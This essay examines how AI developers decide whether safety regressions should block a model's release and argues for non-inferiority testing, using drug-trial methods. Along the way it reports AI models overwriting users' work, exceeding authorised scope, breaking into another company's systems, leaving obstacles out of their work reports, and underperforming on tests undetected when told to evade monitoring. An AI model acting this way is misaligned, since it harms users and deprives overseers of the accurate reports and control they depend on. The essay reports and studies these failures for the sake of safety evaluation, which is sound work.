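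OpenAI wrote that the GPT-5.6 models performed similarly to earlier ones on the challenging prompts, "with the exception of gore". In that category, Sol scored 9.2 points lower than GPT-5.5, Terra 20.0 points lower and Luna 21.5 points lower. OpenAI didn't dismiss these falls as noise. It pointed to additional protections for users it believes are under 18 and explained that the category covers only graphic content, with help for violent acts counted elsewhere. It seems to have decided that a loss on gore mattered less than a loss in some other categories, which a no-regression rule that gives every metric equal priority doesn't allow for.

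GPT-5.6 Sol was also somewhat more likely than GPT-5.5 to overwrite users' work, and its score for avoiding this was 0.83, down from 0.88. OpenAI noted that both models scored 0.44 on a combined metric that requires a model to finish the task without overwriting anything. Sol avoided overwriting less often, but it finished a larger share of the tasks in which it did avoid it. The combined metric therefore lets better performance make up for a loss in safety, a trade-off that a strict rule is meant to prevent.

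The clearest case of a statistically significant loss comes from tests of coding agents. Elsewhere in the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI had GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 continue the same sessions from its staff's coding work, with simulated tools. GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned in several categories. Some specific kinds of misbehaviour showed statistically significant increases, including ignoring users' limits on what code to change and taking action when the user had only asked a question. Nearly all the misbehaviour was low severity. Both models had a 0.01% rate of misbehaviour at the second-highest severity level, and neither reached the highest. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.5 had a low propensity for severe misalignment and released it.

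Weighing severity is reasonable, since a hundred cases of unrequested edits may well matter less than one of sabotage. But the two rates of severe misbehaviour were equal only after rounding to 0.01%, and differences that small are hard to measure even in large samples.

An older case involved GPT-5.2 Instant, a faster version of GPT-5.2. It scored 87.8% on one jailbreak test, compared with 97.6% for GPT-5.1 Instant, according to Promptfoo's *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment*. OpenAI attributed part of the fall to the grader and said the rest appeared to be a real regression on requests for illicit help, which it would investigate for future updates. It also noted that the model still outscored a version of GPT-5 Instant from before GPT-5.1. That comparison was accurate, but a developer that can choose an older baseline can make many regressions look like improvements.

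OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists as a main finding that Astra's "monitorability has decreased" compared with its predecessor. Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. When instructed to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected. OpenAI also reported that Astra was safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in most other ways, with roughly half the rate of higher-severity warnings in simulated coding work. Whether Astra failed a no-regression rule therefore depends on whether monitorability counts as a safety metric. There is a good argument that it should, because poorer monitoring makes every other result about misbehaviour less reliable.

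### Anthropic's approach

Anthropic also releases models that score lower than their predecessors on some safety tests, and it reports the declines. Claude Opus 5.5 came out in September 2026, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes its results on standard safety tests as broadly comparable to those of Claude Opus 5. The newer model gave harmless answers to single requests slightly less often, mainly on requests about illegal drugs. In longer conversations, it did better on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. Its election integrity score was slightly lower but "within the margin of error".

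Anthropic's summary describes only that one fall as within the margin of error. It presents the others as differences between the models and, for the drug requests, says where the fall was concentrated. This is more useful than a general statement that most falls are not significant, although the summary doesn't say how large the falls were. "Within the margin of error" has the same weakness as "not significant", because a smaller test has a wider margin and so a larger fall can be within it.

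Anthropic found that Opus 5.5, working as an agent without the usual extra safeguards, refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. It was also the most willing to help with legitimate security work and with tasks that have both good and bad uses. A model that helps more often will tend to score better on these tasks and worse on refusing malicious requests. A strict rule that covered only malicious requests would reward a developer for making its model refuse more of everything.

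### When OpenAI held a model back

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) said the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) named GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model held back because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

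This block was made on safety grounds and affected a flagship product. But OpenAI doesn't seem to have published how far the model fell short, on which tests, or how much uncertainty there was. It is also unclear whether GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. It may have been, since OpenAI had praised GPT-6 Astra earlier that month for staying within its authorised scope. But OpenAI had also raised its requirements after July, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so GPT-6.1 Astra could have matched its predecessor and still failed.

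The Hugging Face incident led OpenAI to add another kind of block. Astra models had to pass what OpenAI calls blocking alignment evaluations, then go through a period of restricted use, before staff could widely use them as coding agents. OpenAI's description of the evaluations gives no pass mark. OpenAI also tests new models against jailbreaks that worked in earlier rounds of testing. This resembles a no-regression rule for known weaknesses, but OpenAI hasn't said whether a single old jailbreak that works again would stop a launch.

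In mid-November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol. In early tests, both resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it adjusted the models' "refusal boundaries for high-risk requests" in response, as quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi's commentary on OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The models were also more likely to leave out obstacles they had met when reporting on their work. OpenAI said it was investigating the cause, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). So OpenAI tried to fix the first regression before launch and released the models while still investigating the second.

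### What rule would fit these decisions?

The system cards show that these developers don't follow a strict no-regression rule, since releasing even one model with a lower score on one metric would break it. The cards can't show how often a falling score stops a release, because developers publish them for models they release, so any falls in them are ones the developer accepted. A company that blocked nine out of ten candidates over their safety scores could publish the same cards as a company that blocked none.

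OpenAI appears to set a minimum standard for each kind of harm and also to judge the system as a whole. It wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol "meets our safety bar" on sexual content, and that it assesses whether a model's combined protections are sufficient for its capabilities and its access to other systems. The overall assessment includes safeguards outside the model, such as monitors that block unsafe output, whereas the scores on challenging prompts come from the model alone. OpenAI might therefore accept a lower score if it believes another safeguard compensates for it. That can be a good reason to release a model, but an outsider would have to test the safeguards together to check whether OpenAI is right.

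OpenAI says a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. OpenAI's description covers who decides but includes no numerical threshold set in advance.

Anthropic's decisions are hard to predict for a similar reason. Its policy sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help develop novel biological weapons. In November, Anthropic concluded that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the biological weapons threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agreed with the decision but complained that nobody outside the company knew what score would have changed it.

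Besides a published number, Anthropic needs a rule for what to do when the evidence is unclear, because a number wouldn't settle every case. In its report on Opus 5.5, Anthropic said that its internal measures did not show AI doubling the pace of its development for a sustained period. Two months later, thezvi cited an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. That estimate mainly concerned a newer internal model. If the line is a doubling, the estimate neither shows that Anthropic crossed it nor rules it out.

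The European code's condition for "similarly safe or safer" models leaves a similar gap, because it allows for "a negligible margin of error" without setting a number. The condition also favours lower capability scores, though a model can score lower because it recognised the test and held back. When GPT-6.2 Astra's scores fell slightly on some biology tests, thezvi suspected that this had happened. The evidence is indirect, and OpenAI's outside testers disagreed about whether the model's biological abilities had improved, but in a comparison of scores alone, the fall would have counted in the model's favour.

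## What changes when the developer must show that safety has not dropped?

The developer can no longer pass by testing too little. A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the candidate is less safe than the baseline by at least a fixed margin, and the candidate passes only if the data rule out a loss that large. A candidate whose true loss equals the margin passes about 5% of the time, however small the test. But the developer needs a much larger test to reliably pass a candidate that is as safe as the baseline. With a margin of two percentage points, such a candidate in the running example passes a single category only about 41% of the time with 300 prompts. For a 90% chance of passing all 12 categories, the developer would need about 2,430 prompts in each.

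### Reversing the burden of proof

Let *L* be the candidate's true loss in one category, meaning the baseline's true safe rate minus the candidate's, and let *M* be the margin. A test for significant losses assumes that *L* is zero until the data show otherwise. A non-inferiority test assumes that *L* ≥ *M* until the data show that *L* < *M*. If *D* is the measured loss, *p* the flip probability and *n* the number of prompts, the candidate passes if:

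*D* + 1.645 × √(*p*/*n*) < *M*

The left-hand side is the upper confidence bound on the loss, which lies above the true loss about 95% of the time. The margin is a judgement about how much loss is tolerable, and the examples here use a margin of two points.

With 300 prompts and 18 flips, 1.645 standard errors come to 2.3 points. If nine flips go each way, the scores tie, but the upper bound is 2.3 points and the candidate fails. If ten go in the candidate's favour and eight against, it scores 0.7 points higher than the baseline, the upper bound is 1.7 points and it passes. With so few prompts, a candidate has to score higher than the baseline to show that it isn't much worse. In that respect the test is harder to pass than the strict no-regression rule, which allows ties.

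The formula is unreliable when flips are very rare. If no verdict flips, the estimated standard error is zero and the candidate seems certain to pass, even on a test of 24 prompts. Yet a candidate with a true loss of two points could show no flips on 24 prompts 62% of the time. To rule out a two-point loss at the 5% level, the developer would need about 149 prompts with no flips. A method such as Tango's score interval, which Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues used, is better because the interval stays wide when there are few flips.

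### From generic drugs to TOST

The idea comes from drug testing. The maker of a generic drug has to show that the drug delivers about as much of the active ingredient to the blood as the original. In the 1980s many companies used the "power approach", which resembles the requirement for adequate power discussed earlier. They tested for a difference at the 5% level. If they found none, and estimated that the study had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference big enough to matter, they concluded that the drugs were equivalent.

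In *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, Schuirmann (1987), a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), showed that this method, the power approach, can penalise a study for being more precise. In one example, differences of up to 20 units are acceptable and a small study measures a difference of 10. The power approach declares the drugs equivalent if the standard error is 6 units but not if it is 2, because the smaller standard error makes the same difference statistically significant.

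The same thing can happen in a safety test. Suppose the candidate scores one point lower than the baseline. With 1,000 prompts, the loss is not significant and the test has 83% power to detect a two-point loss, so the power approach passes the candidate. With 10,000 prompts, the loss is highly significant and the power approach blocks it. A non-inferiority test with a two-point margin blocks the candidate at 1,000 prompts, where the upper bound on the loss is 2.3 points, and passes it at 10,000, where the upper bound is 1.4 points.

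The power approach also had an unpredictable error rate. Some users thought it wrongly declared equivalence at most 5% of the time, and others thought 20%. Schuirmann calculated a maximum of 6.0% for a study of about 12 people and 9.6% for a larger one, rising towards 20% as studies grew. According to BEBAC's *Post hoc Power*, a specialist's guide, no regulator except the FDA adopted the power approach, and it is now only of historical interest.

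Schuirmann favoured two one-sided tests, or TOST. In the notation used here, a candidate is equivalent to the baseline if it meets both of these conditions:

*D* + 1.645 × √(*p*/*n*) < *M*

*D* − 1.645 × √(*p*/*n*) > −*M*

Together, these tests require the 90% confidence interval for the loss to lie entirely between −*M* and *M*. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error at one end.

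A generic drug needs both tests because too much of a drug can be as harmful as too little. A safety gate usually needs only the first test, since a candidate shouldn't be blocked for being too safe. TOST would block a candidate that was three points safer than the baseline. TOST also needs more data. With 300 prompts and 18 flips, the 90% interval is 4.7 points wide and can't fit between −2 and 2, so no candidate can pass. For a 90% chance of passing one category, an equally safe candidate would need about 1,620 prompts with TOST, compared with 1,290 with the one-sided test.

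A developer can also use one-sided tests for refusals, even though a model can refuse too much as well as too little. The developer can measure unsafe answers to harmful requests and refusals of harmless ones as separate metrics, each with its own one-sided test.

### What a confidence interval can show

If the lower end of the 90% interval is above zero, the loss is statistically significant at the one-sided 5% level. If the upper end is below the margin, the candidate is non-inferior. The table gives examples for one category, with a flip probability of 6% and a two-point margin, and shows gains as negative losses.

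| Prompts | Measured loss | 90% interval for the loss | What the data show | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | −1.0 | −1.7 to −0.3 | The candidate is safer | Release |
| 3,000 | 0 | −0.7 to 0.7 | Any loss is within the margin | Release |
| 3,000 | 1.0 | 0.3 to 1.7 | There is a loss, but it is within the margin | Release |
| 3,000 | 1.6 | 0.9 to 2.3 | There is a loss, which may exceed the margin | Test more |
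| 300 | 0 | −2.3 to 2.3 | Nothing about either question | Test more |
| 3,000 | 3.0 | 2.3 to 3.7 | The loss exceeds the margin | Block |

In the third row, the candidate is almost certainly less safe and still passes. Spotify's *What is a Non-inferiority Test?* gives a similar example, in which a change to an app slows page loading by 20 milliseconds, with an interval of 5 to 35. The margin is 50 milliseconds, so the change passes although it clearly slows the app. European drug regulators accept such results too. According to their guidance, which Nettiksimmons quotes in *Suffering from a Non-inferiority Complex?*, anyone who finds such a result unacceptable has chosen the wrong margin.

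Spotify's full release rule is stricter than its example suggests. Schultzberg and colleagues write that every guardrail metric must pass a non-inferiority test and no metric may show a significant deterioration. The slower page could therefore pass the non-inferiority test and still be blocked for being significantly slower. If a safety gate added the second condition, a large enough test would again block a candidate for a trivial loss. A developer who has set the margin carefully would do better to release the candidate and report the loss.

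A release rule needs a third outcome, besides releasing or rejecting the candidate, for cases like the two "test more" rows. After a tie on 300 prompts, the loss could plausibly be anywhere from −2.3 to 2.3 points. Releasing the candidate would ignore the burden of proof, but treating it as unsafe could send engineers looking for a fault that doesn't exist. Schuirmann similarly argued that failing to show that two drugs are equivalent doesn't show that they differ, and that further studies of the same products might establish equivalence.

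The developer needs to plan the extra testing, because a candidate that gets enough attempts may eventually pass by luck. If its true loss is exactly two points, and the developer checks the result after each of five equal batches of prompts and stops as soon as it passes, its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 13%. A simple remedy is to decide on five checks in advance and hold each to a 1% level. In their simulations, Schultzberg and colleagues avoid the problem by testing non-inferiority only once, after all the data are in, while checking for deterioration ten times along the way with tests designed for repeated checks. The developer should also set a maximum test size and not release a candidate that hasn't passed by then.

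### How many prompts it takes

For a chosen power, the number of prompts needed in one category is:

*n* = *p*(1.645 + *z*)²/(*M* − *L*)²

Here *z* is 1.282 for 90% power. With a flip probability of 6%, a two-point margin and no true loss, *n* is about 1,290. The table shows how often a candidate passes tests of different sizes, assuming independent categories and using a normal approximation.

| Prompts per category | Equally safe, one category | Equally safe, all 12 categories | One point less safe, one category | Two points less safe, one category |
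|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | under 0.01% | 11% | 5% |
| 300 | 41% | under 0.01% | 17% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 10% | 36% | 5% |
| 1,290 | 90% | 29% | 43% | 5% |
| 2,430 | 99% | 90% | 64% | 5% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99% | 5% |

The last column shows how the developer's incentive changes. If the developer blocks only on significant losses, a candidate with a two-point loss passes a 100-prompt test 80% of the time. Under a non-inferiority rule, the same candidate passes 5% of the time. Making the test smaller then only reduces an equally safe candidate's chance of release.

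The required sample size depends heavily on how close the true loss of safety is to the margin. A candidate that is one point less safe needs about 5,140 prompts for a 90% chance of passing one category, while one that is a point safer needs about 570. Nettiksimmons says that expecting a slightly worse result reduces the sample needed, but this comes from a sign error in the formula. In the post's example, the sample should rise from 2,103 to about 2,600 per group, not fall to 1,737.

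Nettiksimmons also notes that non-inferiority tests conventionally use a significance level of 2.5% rather than 5%. At that level, an equally safe candidate would pass one category 29% of the time with 300 prompts, and would need about 1,580 prompts for a 90% chance of passing.

### Passing all 12 categories

Testing many categories for significant losses required a Bonferroni correction, because each test was another chance to block an equally safe candidate by mistake. A non-inferiority rule needs no such correction to limit false passes, because the candidate must pass the test in every category. Suppose it has a true loss of two points or more in one category. It will pass that category's test at most 5% of the time, and having to pass the other 11 tests can only lower its chance of release. The rate of false passes therefore stays at or below 5% however many categories there are, even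 if their errors are correlated.

Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. Schultzberg and colleagues proved the result for Spotify's guardrail metrics and showed that the number of metrics affects power instead. A harmless app change that has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent guardrails has less than an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of passing all ten.

In the running example, an equally safe candidate with 300 prompts per category would pass all 12 tests about once in 46,000 attempts. Under the strict no-regression rule, it would pass about once in 1,400. Even with 1,290 prompts per category, enough for a 90% chance of passing a single test, it would pass all 12 less than 30% of the time.

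The developer can fix this by dividing the acceptable rate of false blocks by the number of categories. With twelve categories and an accepted 10% chance of failing an equally safe candidate, each test can have at most a 0.83% chance of failing it, so each needs at least 99.17% power. That takes about 2,450 prompts per category, which is enough whether or not the errors are correlated across categories. If the categories are independent, 2,430 are enough. Each of the twelve categories needs almost twice as many prompts as a category tested alone, and the total is about 29,000.

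In a non-inferiority test, missing a real regression is a false positive, which the 5% level already controls. Correcting for power protects harmless changes from failing. Spotify's glossary instead calls a missed regression a false negative and says that correcting for power guards against it, which is true of a test that looks for deterioration.

If the developer also blocked candidates that showed significant losses, as Spotify does, the test would need even more prompts. With a combined false alarm rate of 5% for these extra checks, Schultzberg and colleagues' formula gives about 2,730 prompts per category. Their method works only if that false alarm rate is lower than the false-block rate the developer accepts. If the extra checks alone blocked 10% of equally safe candidates, no number of prompts could guarantee such a candidate a 90% chance of release.

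### Testing models inside scaffolds

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, used TOST to test whether safety scores stay about the same when a model runs inside a scaffold, the software that turns a chatbot into an agent. The study compared six models' direct answers with their answers in three scaffolds. The ReAct scaffold lets a model reason and use tools in a loop. The multi-agent scaffold has a second copy of the model criticise the first answer. The map-reduce scaffold splits a question into parts, answers them separately and combines the results. The four benchmarks covered social bias (BBQ), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), sycophancy, and whether the model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones (XSTest and OR-Bench). The study scored 60,112 answers in total.

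Before collecting data, Gringras registered a margin of two points as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model. Across all the benchmarks, ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered the safe rate by about 0.8 points. Both effects were statistically significant but equivalent to zero within the margin, with 90% intervals for the change of −1.2 to −0.3 and −1.4 to −0.3. They are real examples of the third row in the table of intervals. Neither effect remains significant when Claude Opus 4.6 is left out. Map-reduce lowered the safe rate by 7.3 points.

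The results for each benchmark are more informative. The table shows the change in the safe rate in percentage points, with 90% intervals. A negative number means the safe rate fell.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 (−0.7 to 0.3) | −7.6 (−8.6 to −6.5) | −8.3 (−9.2 to −7.5) |
| Sycophancy | 0.3 (−1.1 to 1.7) | 2.1 (0.9 to 3.3) | 0.2 (−1.5 to 2.1) |
| TruthfulQA | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.3) | 4.1 (3.2 to 5.1) | −19.4 (−20.5 to −18.1) |
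| XSTest/OR-Bench | −5.2 (−6.4 to −4.1) | −0.5 (−1.2 to 0.3) | 6.7 (5.0 to 8.4) |

Four of the 12 comparisons met the standard for equivalence, while eight would have passed a one-sided test that checks only for a loss. Of the additional four, three are clear improvements that fail the equivalence test (TOST) because they exceed the margin or might exceed it. The other, map-reduce on sycophancy, fails because its interval extends 0.1 points beyond the margin in the direction of improvement. In the remaining four comparisons, the loss clearly exceeds two points.

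As with the pooled test for compressed models, an overall score can hide a large loss. The multi-agent scaffold was equivalent to direct answers on the pooled score, but it lost 7.6 points on BBQ and offset most of that loss with gains on TruthfulQA and sycophancy. Averaging over models can also hide large changes. Map-reduce barely changed the average sycophancy score, but Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower and Llama 4 18.8 points higher.

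A developer has to test a particular model, and would have far less data than went into these averages. Gringras calculated that 500 questions would give 80% power to detect a drop of about 5.8 points for one model on one benchmark. The calculation ignores pairing, so the detectable drop would be somewhat smaller, but a two-point margin would still need many more questions.

A measurement can also be biased even when its interval is narrow. In a separate experiment, the study compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions, and the safe rates on the safety benchmarks differed by about 5 to 20 points. Part of map-reduce's loss may have the same cause, since the scaffold usually removed the answer options before passing on the parts of a question. If the candidate and the baseline are tested in different formats, the format alone could easily shift the scores by more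 than a two-point margin.

### Testing a repair

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues used a non-inferiority test to check SafeStart, their fix for a safety problem. They had found that running a model with fewer of its expert subnetworks could make it comply with more harmful requests. SafeStart runs all the usual experts while the model reads the prompt and writes the first eight tokens (words or parts of words), then switches to fewer.

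The team tested this on 889 new requests and fixed the analysis plan before generating any answers. Each model answered the same requests with its usual experts and with SafeStart, using a jailbreak prompt that told it not to refuse. SafeStart would pass if the upper end of the 90% interval for the rise in harmful compliance was below three points.

| Model | Rise with fewer experts throughout | Rise with SafeStart | Non-inferior at three points? |
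|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 21.4 points | 0.6 points | Yes |
| OLMoE | 10.3 points | 0.8 points | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 5.8 points | 2.6 points | No |

DeepSeek's result is inconclusive because the measured rise of 2.6 points is below the three-point margin, but the interval extends above it. More testing might not help much. When the team ran the unmodified DeepSeek model twice on an earlier set, about 8% of verdicts changed. At that rate, if the true rise is 2.6 points, the developer would need more than 40,000 requests for a 90% chance of showing that it is below three. Improving the repair would probably take less effort than running that many tests.

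A model can fail a small test even if its measured harmful compliance rises only slightly. The team also combined SafeStart with ACE, which decides for each token which experts to skip, and tested the combination on 448 requests. OLMoE's harmful compliance rose by 1.1 points at one setting and 1.8 at another, but neither result was precise enough to pass.

In the main study of 472 requests, the combined results for the three models were within the three-point margin under both automated graders. Under one grader, the rise was 1.5 points, with a 90% interval of 0.2 to 2.8, so this too was a statistically significant loss within the margin. The evidence is weaker than for the 889 requests because the team chose the margin after running the first two models.

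A pass also applies only to the conditions tested. Under another jailbreak, which dictated the opening words of the answer, SafeStart made a model called Ling-lite 12.5 points more likely to comply, compared with only 6.8 points when the model used fewer experts throughout. A developer who tested only the first jailbreak would have missed this, so the rule has to cover every safety metric that matters.

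### Blocking safe models for lack of data

With 300 prompts per category, this rule would hold back almost all safe models, because 300 prompts are too few to rule out a small drop in safety. A developer could fairly object that these models are held back only for lack of data. But for an equally safe candidate to have a 90% chance of passing one category with 300 prompts, the margin would have to be 4.1 points, which would allow the share of unsafe answers to rise from 5% to 9.1%.

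Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how bad each error is. Suppose again that the candidate is equally likely to be as safe as the old model or two points less safe in one category. With 300 prompts, the non-inferiority test's threshold is right if a false pass is almost four times as bad as a false block, whereas the 5% significance test's threshold is right if a false block is almost four times as bad as a false pass. The non-inferiority test better suits a developer that puts safety first, but it could be the wrong choice if the candidate fixes a serious problem in the old model.

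The computing required is often manageable. Running 29,000 prompts through two models produces about 58,000 answers, slightly fewer than Gringras collected. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues report that generating and grading answers to 1,416 requests takes minutes on a single graphics card, but their models are much smaller than the leading ones, and long agent tasks need far more computing. Averaging several answers to each prompt would reduce the number of prompts needed.

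Writing enough good prompts is harder. If the developer expands a small set of requests into families of 15 variants, and the variants are correlated as assumed earlier, it would need about 12,600 prompts per category instead of 2,430. If it treated the variants as independent, a candidate with a two-point loss would pass a category about 24% of the time.

Adding easy prompts can also hide a loss of safety. Suppose the candidate has a four-point loss on 1,000 difficult prompts, and the developer adds 3,000 that both models always answer safely. The measured loss falls to about one point and its upper bound to about 1.3, so the candidate passes. A grader that misses half of all unsafe answers has a similar effect, because it halves the measured loss. The developer therefore has to fix the mix of prompts in advance and check that the grader can recognise unsafe answers.

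Spotify advises teams to start with tests for significant losses, and to adopt non-inferiority tests after tracking their guardrails through at least a dozen experiments. This makes sense for an app that changes every week, but an AI developer could take years to release a dozen major models. It could get that experience sooner by testing intermediate versions that it doesn't plan to release.

Some safety tests will stay small because they need experts to write the tasks or judge the answers. With 24 prompts, an equally safe candidate has roughly a one in ten chance of passing a non-inferiority test with a two-point margin, so the test is of little use. The developer would have to rely on other evidence, such as expert review or safeguards outside the model, and should say that the test could not rule out a drop in safety.

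## How large a loss should the margin allow?

How large a loss of safety is acceptable depends on how often people will run into the extra failures and how much harm each one does. A non-inferiority test can show that a loss is probably smaller than two percentage points, but not whether a two-point loss is tolerable. The two-point margin in the earlier examples was only an illustration. It would be reasonable for some harms, but for the rarest and most severe ones, any acceptable margin is too small to test.

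Spotify describes the choice of margin as a product decision, not a statistical one. Harmful changes pass if the margin is too loose, but if it is too tight, most changes fail and teams have a reason to drop the metric.

### How drug regulators set a margin

The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) divides the choice of margin into two steps. The drug company first uses earlier trials to estimate how much better the old drug is than a placebo. It needs those trials because the new trial usually has no placebo group, since doctors can't ethically withhold a proven treatment from seriously ill patients. A margin as large as the old drug's entire effect could allow a new drug that does nothing. An international guideline, the FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), therefore caps the margin at the smallest effect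 that the old drug reliably has.

The second step is a clinical judgement about how much of that effect patients can acceptably lose. This judgement nearly always makes the margin smaller. E9, a companion guideline on statistics, describes the usual practice of fixing the margin while designing the trial.

The margin for reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack, was set in these two steps. In earlier trials, the older drug streptokinase had lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points compared with a placebo, and the cautious end of the 95% confidence interval was 2.1 points. The judgement was that a new drug should keep at least half of those 2.1 points, so the margin was 1.05 points. The reteplase trial ruled out a death rate that much higher than streptokinase's, and the FDA approved the drug.

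Half is the usual choice for heart drugs, partly because trials that could rule out a smaller loss would usually be too large to run. The FDA concedes that a smaller limit might be better clinically. For antibiotics, which tend to work far better than a placebo, the usual margin is 10 to 15 percentage points. The FDA accepts a wider margin if, for example, the new drug has fewer serious side effects, and generally wants a narrower one if a treatment failure is irreversible.

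Companies have complained that the second step is subjective. In comments on the FDA's 2010 draft, EFSPI, a federation of statisticians in the European drug industry, called it an "uncomfortable" decision that is probably often not well understood, and proposed requiring only the first step. According to Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*, the final version didn't define the clinical margin any more precisely, and it is hard to see how it could have. EFSPI's proposal would have removed the judgement, but it would also have let a new drug lose almost all of the old one's benefit.

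### What carries over to AI

AI developers don't normally compare their models with anything like a placebo. They could use a version of the model without safety training, but the drug regulators' arithmetic would give strange results. Suppose that version answers 55% of a test's prompts safely and the baseline answers 95% safely. Safety training has an effect of 40 points, so a rule that preserves half of it would allow a loss of 20 points, which would raise unsafe answers from 5% to 25%. To get a two-point margin, the rule would have to preserve 95% of the effect, and there is no reason in the placebo comparison to choose that figure.

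A closer parallel is a trial that compares the side effects of two drugs. The FDA's 2016 guidance doesn't cover drug safety, but the European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) does. It bases the margin for safety comparisons on clinical grounds, such as an acceptable increase in risk. This approach uses only the second step, which is the one an AI developer has to take.

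The regulators' worry about uninformative trials applies fully to AI safety metrics. Sloppy work tends to hide differences between treatments, which makes a drug fail a trial that looks for a difference but lets a worse drug pass a non-inferiority trial. The guidelines use the term assay sensitivity for a trial's ability to tell an effective treatment from a less effective one. Without a placebo group, a drug company can only argue from past trials that its new trial had this ability.

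An AI developer can check directly whether the test would detect a loss of safety by running a deliberately weakened model through it, such as one with part of its safety training removed. If the weakened model also passes, the candidate's pass means very little. Unlike a placebo group in a drug trial, this check leaves no patients untreated, and it adds only half again to the cost of running the two models.

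### Absolute and relative margins

When the share of safe answers falls from 95% to 93%, the loss is two percentage points, but unsafe answers rise by 40%, from 5% to 7%. A rise from 0.05% to 0.07%, the size that OpenAI accepted for sexual content in GPT-5.6 Sol, is also 40%, but only 0.02 percentage points. It adds 20 cases per 100,000 turns of conversation, or 200,000 per billion.

The table compares a margin of two points with a margin of 40%, for three different starting rates.

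| Old failure rate | Highest new rate, two-point margin | Highest new rate, 40% margin | Extra failures per billion turns, 40% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 7% | 20 million |
| 0.05% | 2.05% | 0.07% | 200,000 |
| 0.0005% | 2.0005% | 0.0007% | 2,000 |

The two-point margin is useless for rare failures, since it would let a rate of 0.05% grow 41-fold. It also becomes looser relative to the failure rate as models improve. It allows 40% more failures when a model fails 5% of the time, but would let the rate triple when a model fails 1% of the time.

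The FDA faced a similar problem with heart attack drugs. As general care improved, fewer patients died even without clot-dissolving drugs, so the FDA could no longer safely assume the 2.1-point benefit measured in the old trials. It switched to ratios for later drugs of this type, including tenecteplase, which was tested against alteplase. Alteplase had cut the risk of death to at most 0.78 times the risk with a placebo. To keep half of that benefit, tenecteplase could have a risk of at most 0.89 times the placebo risk. The trial therefore had to show that the death rate with tenecteplase was less than about 1.14 times (0.89/0.78) the rate with alteplase. The upper bound on that ratio was 1.104, and the FDA approved the drug.

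A relative margin can be too loose when failures are common and too strict when they are rare. If a model fails on 40% of a very hard test, a 40% margin would let the rate rise to 56%. If a mild failure happens five times in a million turns, a developer could spend a lot of money ruling out a 40% rise. A developer can require the candidate to stay within limits on both the ratio of its failure rate to the old model's and the number of extra failures.

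### From test scores to harm

The margin should be narrower if each failure does more harm, or if people will encounter more failures. Suppose a model will handle a billion turns before its successor replaces it. If the developer would tolerate 10,000 extra rude replies, the margin is one in 100,000 turns. If it would tolerate only ten extra replies that could help someone hurt another person, the margin is one in 100 million. The European Medicines Agency wrote in an earlier guideline that no rule for choosing a margin could cover all clinical situations, and a single margin for all 12 safety categories would be just as hard to defend.

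Those margins apply to real conversations, and a loss in test-set points is hard to convert into those terms. The number of added unsafe answers depends first on how common the tested requests are. If one turn in 10,000 falls into the tested category, a billion turns contain 100,000 such requests, and a two-point loss adds 2,000 unsafe answers. If one turn in 100 falls into it, the same loss adds 200,000.

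Even that assumes the test prompts are typical of what users ask, but developers often choose prompts because they are hard. Williams and colleagues found that OpenAI's challenging prompts predicted the direction of large changes in real misbehaviour only about half the time. If a test can't reliably predict whether real failures will rise or fall, a developer shouldn't convert a change in its score into a number of people harmed.

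Attackers complicate the conversion further because they can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds 5% of the time, 50 independent attempts succeed at least once 92% of the time. At 7% per attempt, that rises to 97%. The two-point loss hardly matters against a patient attacker, who was likely to succeed against the old model too, but a casual user who asks once is 40% more likely to see a failure.

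Fixed test sets still have some use in setting margins, because they can show that a candidate has become much worse at something. But the developer should first decide how much harm is tolerable in real use, then estimate what loss on the test would correspond to it, leaving a wide allowance for error. If the developer starts from a round number of test points instead, it may never find out how much harm the margin allows.

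### Rare and severe harms

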